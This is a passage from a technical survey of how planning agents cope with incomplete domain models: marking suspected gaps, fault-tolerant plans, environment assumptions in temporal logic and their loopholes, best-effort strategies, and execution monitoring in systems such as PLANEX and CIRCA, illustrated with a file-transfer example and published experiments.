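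Weber and Bryce also built an agent, Goalie, that learns which suspected gaps are real as it acts. If it deletes a locked file, it learns that the file doesn't have to be unlocked first. If nothing happens, it infers that one of the possible preconditions it ignored is probably real, and it can make a new plan. On longer problems, Goalie generally took fewer actions and replanned less often when its plans took the marks into account. But planning this way was often slower, sometimes by a factor of ten, so it makes most sense when avoiding failed actions matters more than saving computing time.

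### Surviving a limited number of faults

Marks suit doubts that have a fixed answer, but not actions that normally work and occasionally fail. If the designer lists every such failure as an outcome, there may be no strong plan left, as happened when the disk model grew.

In *Fault Tolerant Planning*, Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004) limit how many faults a plan has to survive. The designer gives each action one normal outcome and any number of faulty ones. An *n*-fault-tolerant plan reaches the goal in every execution with at most *n* faults. They compare such a plan to a twin-engined aircraft, which can recover from the loss of one engine but perhaps not both.

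An ordinary strong planner can find plans that tolerate up to *n* faults if the designer adds a fault counter to the state. Each faulty outcome adds 1 to the counter. Once the counter reaches *n*, the model allows only normal outcomes.

Suppose each action in the disk model normally succeeds, and the only fault is "nothing happens". No strong plan exists, since every action could fail every time. But "compress; if nothing happens, compress again" tolerates one fault. So does "copy; if nothing happens, compress", provided the agent deletes the original after a successful copy and tries again if the deletion fails.

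If faults are rare and independent, even this limited guarantee is very useful. Suppose a run takes ten actions, each with a 1% chance of a fault. At least one fault occurs in 9.6% of runs, but two or more occur in only 0.4%.

Faults with a common cause are more dangerous. If a disk stays busy, both attempts to compress fail, which counts as two faults, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The designer can add "the disk is now busy" to the faulty outcome, so that a second attempt also fails in the planner's model. A fault-tolerant plan can't include an action if a single fault in it could destroy the only copy of the file, however rare that fault is.

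Jensen and colleagues also wrote a specialised algorithm for one fault. It works backwards from the goal and builds two policies, one for normal operation and one for recovery. It adds an action to the normal policy only if the recovery policy covers every state that a fault in that action could cause. When it can't add any action, it extends the recovery policy and tries again.

In tests on models of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft, a power network and a power plant, this algorithm was about twice as fast as a strong planner with a fault counter. The spacecraft's electrical system had so little redundancy that Jensen and colleagues could include only two of the four original errors. In a model of a Belgian steel plant, where a fault could permanently disable a machine, only a version of their algorithm that used estimates to guide its search performed well.

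In *Fault-Tolerant Planning Under Uncertainty*, Pineda and colleagues (2013) found that an agent that keeps replanning as it acts can perform nearly optimally even when it meets more than *n* faults. However, the guarantee still covers only *n* faults.

### Using two models

Marks and fault lists both require the designer to say what might be wrong. *Tolerance of Design Faults* (Powell, Arlat and colleagues, 2011) describes a method without this requirement, in which engineers write two different models of the same system in the hope that they won't contain the same mistakes. Ciolek and colleagues rank their models by how much they assume, but here neither model is more cautious than the other.

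The example is a simulated planetary rover that has to photograph rocks, communicate with an orbiter and return to its starting point. One model was mature, had already controlled a real robot, and described positions by coordinates. The other was new and deliberately different, and used named places instead.

A coordinating program makes a plan from one of the rover's two models and switches to the other if planning takes too long, an action fails, or the rover finishes the plan without achieving all its goals. The program can return to the first model later, since a good plan may fail because of an unexpected obstacle. The rover can't find mistakes by comparing the plans from the two models, because there are usually many good plans and they may look nothing alike.

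The researchers introduced 28 faults into the mature model, one at a time, and ran each faulty version 48 times in different worlds and missions. The second model reduced the proportion of failed missions by 41% in the three easier worlds, and by 29% with the hardest one included. Even so, the rover with two models, one of them faulty, did worse than a rover with a single correct model. The two-model rover noticed a bad plan only after something had gone wrong, and by then some goals could be out of reach. Powell and colleagues suggest checking plans before the rover carries them out, but their prototype didn't do this.

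The researchers put faults in only one of the models, so the experiment couldn't show how often two engineers would leave out the same thing. Powell and colleagues note that related faults are a main cause of failure in systems that combine separately written programs. The method also depends on the agent noticing the failure. An agent that can't detect a truncated copy never switches to the other model, even if that model would have prevented the loss.

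### Gaps that nobody marked

Removing a mark can raise a plan's score without making the plan safer, just as removing an outcome can turn a weak plan into a strong one. A score of 1 means only that none of the designer's stated doubts would make the plan fail. If compress occasionally destroys the file and nobody has marked that effect, the score is still 1. A fault counter has the same problem, because it counts only the faults the designer has listed.

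Suppose the designer thinks there is a probability *u* that the real model isn't among the candidates. A plan with robustness *R* then has a chance of success between (1 − *u*)*R* and (1 − *u*)*R* + *u*. If *R* is 1 and *u* is 0.2, the chance of success is between 80% and 100%. Adding marks may reduce *u*, but computing *R* more accurately doesn't.

Designers often know where their knowledge is incomplete. In one of Weber and Bryce's problems, a printer's documentation doesn't list the paper sizes that some of its modules accept. In another, biologists don't yet know all the reactions in a chemical pathway. It makes sense to plan for these known gaps even though there may be others.

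This is a good reason to use marks, but it doesn't show how many failures they would catch. Nguyen and colleagues say that experts can often point to the incomplete parts of a model, and Jensen and colleagues say that uncertain outcomes in real systems often come from infrequent errors, but neither group measures this. Tests of the Remote Agent's planner offer some indirect evidence. The cases that testers built partly around their own suspicions found two-thirds of the reported bugs, although these were bugs in the software and its model rather than unexpected events in space.

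Experiments on planning with marks can't settle the question either, because they usually guarantee that the marks are in the right places. Weber and Bryce's simulator chose the real model from among the candidates. Pereira and Meneguzzi (2018), in *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models*, studied the related task of working out another agent's goal. They made incomplete models by removing information from complete ones and adding marks for possible preconditions and effects. A more informative test would have designers mark a model before anyone uses it, then count how many later failures involved something they had marked.

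Suspicions may also come from people other than the designer. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) describes a planner that starts with a model missing some features. It uses examples of how people carry out tasks to work out a set of candidate models, then looks for the plan most likely to succeed across them. In tests on standard planning problems and a simulated robot, this raised the success rate without increasing plan cost much. If people always compare the two files before deleting the original, a planner might infer that copies are sometimes incomplete, even if the designer never thought of it. But if those people don't know about truncated copies either, their examples are unlikely to help.

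## How can assumptions about the environment be made explicit?

A designer who marks a possible precondition records a doubt about a single action. Other assumptions concern the whole run: that nobody edits the file before the agent deletes it, for instance, or that a server which is down eventually comes back. Designers can write these in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing sequences of states and actions. LTL adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

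- X *p* means that *p* holds at the next step.
- F *p* means that *p* holds now or at some later step.
- G *p* means that *p* holds now and at every later step.

The operators combine, so GF *p* means that *p* holds infinitely often. In the disk example, G(copy → X *present*) means that the original is still on the disk after every attempt to copy it. This is a safety property, because a single bad step violates it. Fairness for copying is GF copy → GF(copy ∧ X *copied*), which means that if the agent tries to copy infinitely often, it succeeds infinitely often. This is a liveness property, because it requires something to happen but sets no deadline.

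### Assumptions as sets of environments

*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) works out which formulas make sense as assumptions about the environment, since not all of them do. It treats the agent and its environment as two players. An environment strategy fixes how the world responds to every possible sequence of the agent's actions, and an assumption is the non-empty set of strategies the agent considers possible. A plan solves the problem if it reaches the goal against every strategy in that set.

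An assumption written as a formula allows only the environment strategies that make the formula true whatever the agent does. "The agent eventually copies the file" therefore can't be an assumption, because the agent may choose not to copy it and no environment strategy can force it to. The set of allowed strategies would be empty, and with no strategies to test plans against, every plan would count as reaching every goal.

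A domain model is itself an assumption about the environment. It allows only environments that begin in a listed start state and where each available action has one of its listed outcomes. If the agent takes an action whose precondition is false, the model allows anything to happen from then on. A designer can add further assumptions to the model. Strong-cyclic planning, for example, adds fairness, while strong planning adds none.

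Requiring a plan to make the implication "assumption → goal" true in every execution differs from requiring it to reach the goal in every environment that guarantees the assumption. Suppose the environment decides whether to sound an alarm, and the agent then decides whether to press a button. The assumption is "if the alarm sounds, the agent presses", and the goal is "if the alarm sounds, the agent doesn't press". An environment can guarantee this assumption only by never sounding the alarm, so every plan reaches the goal in such environments. But a plan to always press the button violates the implication if the alarm does sound.

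To solve a planning problem under an assumption, tools can search for a plan that satisfies the implication. Aminof and colleagues prove that any such plan also solves the problem under the assumption, and that one exists whenever the problem can be solved under the assumption. In the worst case, the search takes time exponential in the size of the domain model and doubly exponential in the length of the formulas.

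### Two loopholes in the implication

An implication is true whenever its first part is false. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a coach who promises to win a match as long as no player gets injured, and who can therefore keep the promise by injuring a player.

Their technical example is a controller that must grant every request at the next step. The assumption is that the environment makes requests infinitely often but never repeats one before the controller has granted it. A controller that never grants anything satisfies the implication that if the assumption holds, every request is granted. After the first request, the environment must either repeat it too early or stop making requests, and both violate the assumption.

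The second loophole appears when the assumption fails for some other reason. Suppose a flight control system has to work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the implication is already true, so the system may stop serving planes. A synthesis tool that minimizes the size of the controller may produce such a system, because a controller that does nothing in these cases is small.

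The definition in the 2018 paper rules out the coach's trick at the start of a run. It also rules out the assumption about requests, because no environment can satisfy that assumption against a controller that never grants a request. It doesn't help with the extra planes, because the plan doesn't have to handle an environment that sends too many.

Bloem and colleagues propose four goals for a system that depends on assumptions, and compare how well existing methods meet them:

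| Goal | What the system should do | Methods that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Be correct | Meet its guarantees whenever the assumptions hold | The plain implication, robust synthesis, best-effort strategies, assume-guarantee synthesis |
| Don't be lazy | Meet them as well as possible even when the assumptions fail | Robust synthesis, quantitative synthesis |
| Never give up | Try to meet them even when it can't be sure of succeeding | Best-effort strategies, asking a human to take over, planning with probabilities |
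| Cooperate | Help the environment to satisfy the assumptions, or at least not prevent it | Assume-guarantee synthesis, methods that treat the other components as rational |

Robust synthesis requires that small violations of the assumptions lead to only small violations of the guarantees, with size measured, for example, by the number of steps at which each fails. Quantitative synthesis scores each run and looks for the controller with the best score. Assume-guarantee synthesis designs two components together, and each must keep working if the other is replaced with any version that meets its own specification. Error-resilient synthesis partly meets the second goal. Like the fault-tolerant plans of Jensen and colleagues, it tolerates a limited number of violations, but it restarts the count after a long enough period without violations.

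None of the methods in the comparison meets all four goals, and some of the goals conflict in practice. For example, a controller that is optimal against random events may lose to an adversary that a more cautious controller would beat.

### Best-effort strategies

When assumptions about the environment are explicit, a policy is best-effort if no other policy dominates it. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment that satisfies the assumptions and better in at least one.

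De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis*, describe how to build a best-effort strategy for any problem:

1. In states from which the agent can guarantee the goal, follow a strategy that does so.
2. In other states from which the goal is still possible, follow a strategy that reaches it if the environment cooperates.
3. In the remaining states, do anything, because nothing can help.

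No rival dominates this strategy. Suppose a rival takes a different action in a state of the second kind. No strategy guarantees the goal from there, so some environment makes the rival fail after that action. Because an environment can respond differently to different actions, there is one that makes the rival fail but lets the original strategy succeed.

Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021), in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, show that finding a best-effort strategy has the same worst-case complexity as ordinary synthesis from LTL. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) reports only a small overhead in practice compared with looking for a strong plan.

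Despite its name, a best-effort strategy may be a bad one. In the disk model where both copy and compress can destroy the file, starting with either is best-effort, because each succeeds in some environments where the other fails. This holds even if copy destroys the file half the time and compress does so once in a million runs, since the definition ignores probabilities.

Doing nothing is not a best-effort strategy, although it is the only way to be sure of keeping the file. The goal requires free space, so an agent that does nothing always fails, while one that copies sometimes succeeds. Under the definition, a full disk and a lost file are equally bad failures. A designer who would rather have a full disk than a lost file needs to make the file's survival a separate requirement and guarantee that first.

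### Plans that reveal a false assumption

A plan can rely on an assumption more safely if the agent will find out when the assumption is false. But an agent that can't see the whole state may be unable to tell whether an assumption has failed, or whether the failure threatens the plan.

*Generating Safe Assumption-Based Plans for Partially Observable, Nondeterministic Domains* (Albore and Bertoli, 2004) defines a plan as safe if it succeeds whenever the assumption holds, and if a monitor detects any failure of the assumption that endangers success. Whether the monitor can detect such a failure depends on the plan's actions, because they determine what the agent observes.

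Suppose the assumption is that every copy on the server is complete. "Copy; if copied then delete, else compress" isn't safe in this sense, because the agent sees the same thing whether or not the copy is truncated. The plan becomes safe if the agent compares the contents of the two files before deleting the original. Comparing the remote copy with a stored checksum after the deletion would also reveal the truncation, but the original would already be gone. "Compress" is already safe, because an incomplete copy on the server doesn't affect it.

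The agent can also ignore failures that don't matter. In Albore and Bertoli's experiments, safe plans minimized the need for replanning, and the planner still generated them efficiently. But a safe plan protects the agent only against failures of the stated assumption, so the agent can still lose a colleague's last-minute edits.

### Robot supervisors that abandon their task

A reasonable assumption can create the coach's loophole by accident. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, found this while generating supervisors for robots. A supervisor chooses the robot's next action, such as moving or picking up an item, each time the previous one reports completion or failure. The researchers wrote their specifications in GR(1), a restricted form of LTL that makes synthesis faster. With their tool, the supervisor must obey its safety rules as long as the environment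 obeys its own, but it need not reach the goal if the environment violates a liveness assumption.

If an action can fail every time, no supervisor can guarantee a goal that needs it to succeed. The researchers compared two ways to deal with this. "System-Goal" weakens the guarantee: infinitely often, either the supervisor reaches the goal or some action fails. If only finitely many failures occur, the supervisor must reach the goal. "Fair-Outcome" keeps the original guarantee and adds an assumption for each action that can fail:

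> GF(attempt → X completed)

This formula was supposed to mean that repeated attempts eventually succeed. But it is also true if the supervisor infinitely often does something other than attempt the action. In a simulated delivery task, the supervisor has to log each failed move before it tries again. Logging is not an attempt to move, so the environment can make every move fail and still satisfy the formula, and no supervisor can guarantee a delivery.

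The natural repair is to add a "pending" flag, which turns on when the supervisor attempts an action and stays on until the action completes. The assumption becomes GF(pending → X completed). A supervisor now exists, but it can attempt a move that fails and never try again. The flag then stays on forever and the move can't complete, so the assumption is false and the supervisor no longer has to meet its guarantees. In one strategy, the robot could keep trying to put down an item and never move again.

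The table shows the results for the five tasks in which actions can fail. A trap is a part of the strategy from which the supervisor can never reach its goal.

| Task | System-Goal | Fair-Outcome | Fair-Outcome with pending flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine | Usable | Usable | Usable |
| River-crossing puzzle | Usable | No supervisor exists | Usable |
| Delivery | Usable | No supervisor exists | Trap |
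| Delivery with closed doors | Usable | No supervisor exists | Trap |
| Quadcopter flight | Usable | Usable | Trap |

The two Fair-Outcome results for delivery with doors cover only one of the two encodings described below. The quadcopter's supervisor can satisfy plain Fair-Outcome because its goal includes ending the mission after a failure.

In the simpler delivery task, all 44 supervisors with the pending flag contained a trap. Conner and colleagues added a guarantee that the supervisor would keep retrying pending actions, but it made no difference because violating the assumption also released the supervisor from the new guarantee.

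They also compared two encodings of the supervisor's choice of action. The "one-hot" encoding has a separate true-or-false variable for each action, and the "enumerated" encoding stores the choice as a number. With System-Goal and no pending flag, these were the times needed to establish that a supervisor exists:

| Task | One-hot | Enumerated |
|---|---|---|
| River-crossing puzzle | 0.054 s | 0.091 s |
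| Delivery | 449 s | 149 s |
| Delivery with closed doors | 25,842 s | 235 s |
| Quadcopter flight | 19.7 s | 9.3 s |

The figures for delivery with doors come from single runs, and the others are averages over at least 20 orders of declaring the variables. In a further test of the enumerated encoding on delivery with doors, changing only this order made the slowest run take 99 times as long as the fastest. The encoding mainly affected the amount of computation needed for synthesis and the size of the supervisor. The retry rule determined whether the supervisor would abandon its task, which could not be predicted from the synthesis time or the number of variables.

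### Does writing an assumption down make it truer?

Writing an assumption down makes it easier for people to dispute. An engineer who overlooks a missing outcome in a long domain model might immediately object to the statement "the server never deletes files". The agent can also monitor some assumptions while it runs.

The drawback is that adding assumptions, like removing outcomes from a list, makes a guarantee easier to prove. If two assumptions contradict each other, the guarantee holds for every plan. An assumption such as "copy always succeeds" is consistent but too strong.

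Some tools propose assumptions. Bloem and colleagues describe a method that takes a guarantee no system can meet and computes an assumption, as weak as possible, that would make it achievable. This is useful if engineers then check whether the assumption holds in the environment. The proof is no evidence that it does, because the method selects the assumption to make the proof possible.

Several checks can catch bad assumptions before anyone relies on them. The first, from the 2018 paper, tests whether some environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the agent does. This rules out contradictory assumptions, but running this check on LTL formulas can be as hard as synthesis itself. *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) requires the same condition for assumptions written in a version of LTL for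 finite sequences.

A stricter check, called well-separation, tests whether the supervisor can make the assumptions about the environment fail from later states as well as from the start. The tool removes the supervisor's own rules and replaces its goal with an impossible one. If the supervisor can still win from some state that the environment's rules allow, it can only do so by making the assumptions fail. The tool can then search for a small set of assumptions that makes this possible.

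In the experiments by Conner and colleagues, every specification that produced a trap failed this check, but so did several that produced usable supervisors. One false alarm in the delivery task involved the assumption that the robot never carries two items. The check didn't account for the supervisor's rule against picking up a second item, so it included states that the supervisor would never allow. Rewriting the assumption to refer to the next state removed this warning in all seven versions tested without changing the strategies. The check can also be slow. For one handwritten specification, it hadn't finished after 12 hours, although establishing that a supervisor existed had taken about 65 minutes.

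Conner and colleagues therefore also check the finished strategy for traps, dead ends and violations of the rules for starting actions and reporting results. A strategy that passes always has a path to its goal, but it might loop forever without taking that path. For the quadcopter, aborting the flight also counts as reaching the goal.

A designer can also remove each assumption in turn and run the synthesis again. If the guarantee still holds, the assumption was unnecessary, and the system no longer depends on whether it is true.

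The assumption "copy always succeeds" could pass all these checks, because it could be true in some environment. To find out whether it is true of a particular machine, someone has to inspect the machine or its logs. The supervisors also depend on an assumption, that each action reports its result correctly. When a real quadcopter temporarily lost its position tracking, the flight software reported a failure and the supervisor landed the aircraft as intended. If the software had reported success, the proof would have been no reason to expect a safe landing.

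## How can an agent tell that it has left its model?

The quadcopter landed safely because its flight software detected the loss of position tracking and reported it. An agent can detect some such problems itself by comparing what it observes with what its domain model allows or its plan needs. This is called execution monitoring, and it has two main forms.

### Is the new state on the list?

After each action, the agent can check whether it observes one of the listed successors, which are the states that the action's listed outcomes lead to. In the disk example, copying from {*present*} has two listed successors, {*present*, *tried*, *copied*} and {*present*, *tried*}. If the agent observes {*tried*, *free*} instead, it raises an alarm.

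If the agent sees the states before and after an action correctly, an alarm proves that the model is wrong, because a correct model lists every state that could follow. The alarm doesn't show which part is wrong. The action may have an unlisted outcome or precondition, or someone else may have changed the disk.

The absence of an alarm from the successor check is much weaker evidence than an alarm. Of the five gaps in the disk model, the check misses the colleague's edit and the truncated copy. It catches the other three, but it catches the old copy on the server only if the agent also compares the observed start state with the designer's description. A run may also pass because the unlisted outcome didn't occur that time.

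The check becomes weaker as the designer lists more outcomes. After the first copy, fourteen of the sixteen possible states would raise an alarm because the model doesn't list them. If the designer lists all sixteen as outcomes of every action, no observation can contradict the model. A shorter list makes a guarantee easier to prove and also leaves more observations that would contradict the model.

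Sensors make mistakes too, and even a low error rate can make most alarms false. Suppose the model is wrong on one step in 1,000, the sensors misread one state in 100, and every error of either kind raises an alarm. Then only about one alarm in 11 comes from an error in the model.

### Can the rest of the plan still work?

An unexpected state doesn't always matter. If copying turns out to move the file, the agent reaches {*tried*, *copied*, *free*}, which isn't a listed successor but is a goal state. So the agent can also check whether the conditions that the rest of the plan needs still hold.

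For a plan that is a fixed sequence, the agent can compute these conditions backwards from the goal. It starts with the conditions needed after an action, removes those that the action makes true, and adds the action's preconditions. (If the action makes one of the needed conditions false, the sequence can't work.) This step is called regression. For the plan "copy, delete", with the goal that the disk has room and a remote copy exists, it gives:

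| Point in the plan | What the rest of the plan needs |
|---|---|
| After delete | *free* and *copied* |
| Before delete | *present* and *copied* |
| Before copy | *present* |

Robot researchers developed this check at the Stanford Research Institute in the early 1970s. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, distinguished the external world from the robot's internal model of it, and actions from the robot's descriptions of them. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described the first version of PLANEX, which carried out plans made by the STRIPS planner. Before each step, PLANEX checked the plan's sets of conditions from last to first. If the final set held, the task was done. Otherwise the robot took the action that followed the latest set that held, or made a new plan if none did.

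Fikes illustrates this procedure with an imagined task in which a robot has to push three boxes together. Its model puts the first box in the wrong place, omits another box that is in the way, and shows a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the unknown box, adds it to the model and tries again. When it doesn't find the first box where it expected, it takes a picture and discovers that the box is already next to the second one, so it skips pushing those two together. At the closed door, none of the sets of conditions holds, and the robot plans a route through two other doors.

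Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, stored a plan's conditions in a "triangle table", which shows which action produces each condition and which later action needs it. They wanted the robot to tell at every step whether the plan had worked so far, which part to carry out next, and whether that part was possible in the current state. Fritz later pointed out that each set of conditions in the table is exactly the regression of the goal through the remaining actions.

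Passing this check doesn't guarantee success. Fikes states that the remaining steps will complete the task if both the conditions hold and the actions have the effects described in the model. An agent that has just found one of those descriptions wrong has reason to doubt the others.

A strong plan needs no separate calculation, because the planner works backward from the goal and also covers states the agent never expected to visit. If the agent lands in one of them, the original proof still applies from there, as long as later actions have only listed outcomes.

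### Plans that allow several orders

A fixed sequence can fail this check even though the same actions would work in another order. In *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression* (2011), Muise, McIlraith and Beck therefore monitor partial-order plans, which specify only the orderings that matter. They build on Fritz and McIlraith (2007), who formalized the check for sequences. A partial-order plan is still usable if, in at least one permitted order, some final stretch of the plan works from the current state.

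Muise and colleagues calculate the conditions for all the orders together and store them in a decision diagram. The agent follows a path through the diagram, checking one fact at a time, until it reaches an action from the shortest stretch of the plan that will still reach the goal. Even for plans with only one order, this lookup was 2 to 17 times faster than checking each set of conditions in turn.

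On five standard planning domains, the partial-order plans covered between 1 and 2.5 times as many states as fixed sequences. These figures measure robustness only approximately, because the count includes states that are impossible or the agent could never reach.

In a domain designed to show the partial-order plan's advantage, a random fact became false before every step. The partial-order plan always reached the goal, while the success rate of the fixed sequence fell towards zero as the plans grew longer. Another fixed sequence would also have succeeded every time, but the planner had not picked it. The diagrams can become very large, because *k* actions that can go in any order produce 2ᵏ − 1 different sets of conditions. This became unmanageable above about 15 actions.

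### Which conditions are worth watching?

Checking can take a lot of time or effort. Reading a large file back from a server may take as long as copying it there, and a delivery company may have to send someone to look at a road. The result of an early check may also go out of date, since a traffic jam on a road that the driver will reach in three hours may clear by then. But a driver who finds out about the jam only on joining it has few good alternatives left.

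Boutilier (2000), in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, treats whether to check a plan's preconditions as a decision about the value of information. Suppose a driver is about to take the last road of a route, and there is a 10% chance that it is closed. If the driver learns of the closure beforehand, the best alternative is worth 8 points. If the driver finds out at the barrier, the best remaining route is worth 5. Checking beforehand is then worth 0.1 × (8 − 5) = 0.3 points, so the driver should check only if doing so loses less than 0.3 points.

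The calculation becomes harder when there are several chances to check. Whether to check now depends on whether the driver will check again later, and an unreliable report only changes the probability that the road is closed. An exact solution has to consider every combination of conditions that might have failed, which took 2.7 hours for one three-step plan on a computer of the time.

Boutilier's approximation solves a small problem for each precondition, as though no other precondition could fail. As the agent carries out the plan, it makes every check that the separate solutions call for, and abandons the plan if any one solution calls for that. The approximation took under six seconds for the three-step plan, and about four hours for a plan with 400 steps.

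The decisions for the three-step plan were on average within 5% of the best possible value, though the worst was 17% below it. When the agent was at least 90% sure of every precondition, all its decisions were optimal. A refined version accounts for several small risks that together justify abandoning the plan. On a five-step problem, it did 11% better on average in the range of beliefs where these combined risks mattered most.

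The method needs estimates of how likely each precondition is to fail, how accurate each check is, and what the alternative plans are worth. It also assumes that preconditions fail independently. It can help a designer decide how often to check a known condition, such as whether the file is unlocked, but it can't put a value on checking a condition that nobody has thought of.

### CIRCA: tests for unplanned states

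An agent with strict deadlines must fit its checks into the time available. Musliner, Durfee and Shin (1995), in *World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans*, describe the Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture (CIRCA), which separates planning from acting. A planner takes as long as it needs to prepare a set of rules, each with a test and an action. A second system runs the rules in a repeating schedule based on their worst-case running times. In one example, a robot arm must pack a part before the next one arrives. The rule for this takes at most 2.7 seconds and must run at least once every 11.2 seconds.

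When the necessary rules don't fit in the schedule, CIRCA's planner ignores the least likely events and tries again, so the timing guarantee assumes those events won't happen.

Atkins, Durfee and Shin, in *Detecting and Reacting to Unplanned-for World States* (1996, with a conference version in 1997), added a way to notice when such assumptions fail. They start from the premise that an agent won't notice anything unexpected unless looking for it is one of its scheduled tasks. They define three classes of state to look for:

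- **Deadend** states are ones that the planner expected and considers safe, but from which the current plan can't reach the goal. Either no action in the model would help ("by necessity") or the planner didn't choose one that would ("by choice"). Only the first kind is a dead end in the sense used for the disk.
- **Removed** states are ones that the planner ignored, because they were unlikely, to make the schedule fit.
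- **Imminent-failure** states are ones that the planner thought the agent couldn't reach, and from which a single event in the model leads to disaster.

The planner uses a different method to list the states in each class. For deadend states, it follows the planned actions forward from each expected state and keeps the states from which those actions never lead to the goal. For removed states, it puts the unlikely events back into the model and lists the new states that appear. For imminent-failure states, it lists every state that satisfies the conditions under which a disaster can happen, then leaves out the expected states.

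Testing for every state on these lists would take too long, so the planner gives each list to ID3, a program that learns decision trees, along with expected states that don't belong to the class. ID3 looks for a small set of tests that separates the two groups. If an aircraft's model doesn't include the landing gear retracting by itself, checking whether the gear is up may be enough.

A general alarm for any state the planner didn't expect would amount to a successor check that ignores the previous state. Atkins and colleagues considered such an alarm, but ID3 would need a list of every state the model can represent, and building that list could take far too long.

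When one of the tests detects a state, CIRCA responds as follows:

1. The acting system sends the current value of every feature to the planner.
2. The planner chooses the subgoal nearest to the final goal that is possible from this state.
3. It works out every state that the agent might reach while planning continues, since the old rules are still running.
4. It makes a plan that works from all of those states and sends it to the acting system.

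This works only if the planner finishes before a disaster happens. In the experiments, Atkins and colleagues assumed the aircraft was high enough and far enough from the runway to give the planner time. For situations that leave less time, they suggested limiting the planning time or preparing reactions in advance.

They tested the system in an F-16 flight simulator. In each of seven runs, the landing gear went up unexpectedly during the final approach:

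| Run | State detected | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (no tests running) | Landed with the gear up | Crash |
| 2 | None (no tests running) | Flew straight ahead until the fuel ran out | Crash |
| 3 | Deadend by necessity | Circled until the fuel ran out | Crash |
| 4 | Deadend by necessity | Circled, and the gear happened to come down | Safe landing |
| 5 | Deadend by choice | Circled and lowered the gear | Safe landing |
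| 6 | Removed | Circled and lowered the gear | Safe landing |
| 7 | Imminent failure | Circled and lowered the gear | Safe landing |

In runs 3 and 4 the model contained no command for lowering the gear, so the agent could notice the problem but do nothing except circle. A test with another aircraft on a collision course gave similar results. These runs show that the mechanism works on faults chosen by its designers, but they don't measure how often it would catch others.

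Run 7 is the most encouraging because the planner's model contained no event that could raise the gear. The designer only had to know that landing with the gear up is disastrous. Listing the disasters is often easier than listing all the ways they might happen.

The crashes in runs 2 and 3 also show that the model omits fuel exhaustion. The planner treats a deadend state as safe because no event in the model leads from it to disaster, but an aircraft that holds its altitude for long enough runs out of fuel.

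CIRCA can't test for states that its features don't describe. Atkins and colleagues call these states "unmodeled" and exclude them from the study, since the planner would need a way to discover new features before it could consider them. When building the tests for imminent failure, they also assume that the model includes every event that leads directly to disaster. If the model had no feature for the landing gear, the planner could not write a test for it, and the aircraft would land as in run 1.

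### Working out what went wrong

Suppose the disk agent tries to delete the file and nothing happens. Waiting may help if another program has locked the file, but it won't help if the agent doesn't have permission to delete it. To choose a response, the agent needs to detect the failure and identify its cause.

*Intelligent Execution Monitoring in Dynamic Environments* (Fichtner, Großmann and Thielscher, 2003) describes an office delivery robot that uses FLUX to tell when it has left its model. When an action fails, the robot searches for abnormalities that would explain the failure, in its earlier actions as well as the latest one. The designer ranks the possible explanations by likelihood and can put "inexplicable failure" last, for cases where nothing else fits.

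In one demonstration, the robot carried one book for Steffen and another for Sylvia. It visited Steffen first, and he took a book. On its way to Sylvia, the robot found a door blocked by an obstacle, recorded the door as unreachable, and took another route. Sylvia then refused the remaining book.

The robot had no sensor for its tray. Either Sylvia's book had fallen out on the way, or Steffen had taken it by mistake. The designer had ranked a mix-up as more likely whenever both items were in the tray at an earlier delivery, so the robot returned to Steffen, exchanged the books and delivered the right one to Sylvia. If Steffen hadn't had her book, the remaining explanation would have been that it was lost.

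The mistake happened at Steffen's desk, but nothing looked wrong there. The robot discovered it one delivery later and traced it to an action that had appeared to succeed. This is an advantage over a monitor that only compares the latest state with the list. However, the robot could trace the mistake only because the designer had listed a mix-up as a possible abnormality.

The robot also timestamps each observation of something that may change, such as an open door or a blocked path, and deletes it after a fixed period. Otherwise, a robot that once saw every route to an office closed might wait forever. But after deleting an observation, the robot may return to a door that is still blocked.

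Fichtner and colleagues acknowledge that ranking explanations in advance involves a lot of speculation. They suggest that the robot could instead test each possible explanation with further sensing. In the disk example, the agent could check the file's lock status and permissions before deciding whether to wait.

### Errors that the agent can't see

An agent can't compare its model with anything it doesn't observe. Descriptions of monitoring systems sometimes leave observation to another part of the agent. For example, *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) assumes that new information reaches the monitor as logical statements. If the disk agent receives the statement "*copied* is true", neither kind of check can reveal that the copy is truncated.

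The agent can detect some of these cases with extra sensing, such as comparing the two files before deleting the original. In the log of 1,000 copies described earlier, 12 were truncated. At that rate, the comparison is worthwhile if losing the file would be more than about 83 times as bad as making the comparison.

A second check adds little if it can fail for the same reason as the first. For example, a server's directory may list a file with the right name and size before all of its contents have arrived, so an agent that checks the name and then the size relies on the same directory twice. Comparing the contents gives more independent evidence, unless the server returns a temporary copy from memory that it later fails to save.

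To catch a colleague's edit, the agent can check when the file was last changed just before deleting it. More frequent checks shorten the gap between the last check and the deletion but don't eliminate it. Locking the file before the last check prevents edits during that gap if the colleague's program respects the lock, but this changes the plan instead of just monitoring it.

### Alarms that come too late

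When a failed transfer destroys the original file, the agent's alarm is correct, but the only copy is already gone. Monitoring is therefore most useful just before an action that the agent can't undo. It can't help when the first visible sign of an error is the harm itself. In that case, the designer needs to give the agent a different action, such as copying the file to another local disk before starting the transfer.

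### Failures that never show

Even perfect sensing can't reveal every false assumption, but it can reveal when an action violates a safety property. For example, if copying a file removes the original, an agent that can see whether the original is present will notice at that step.

"The transfer eventually succeeds" is a liveness property, so no finite record can contradict it. However many attempts have failed, the next one might still work. Even if someone has switched off the server for good, the successor check never detects a mismatch, because the model lists failure as a possible outcome of every attempt.

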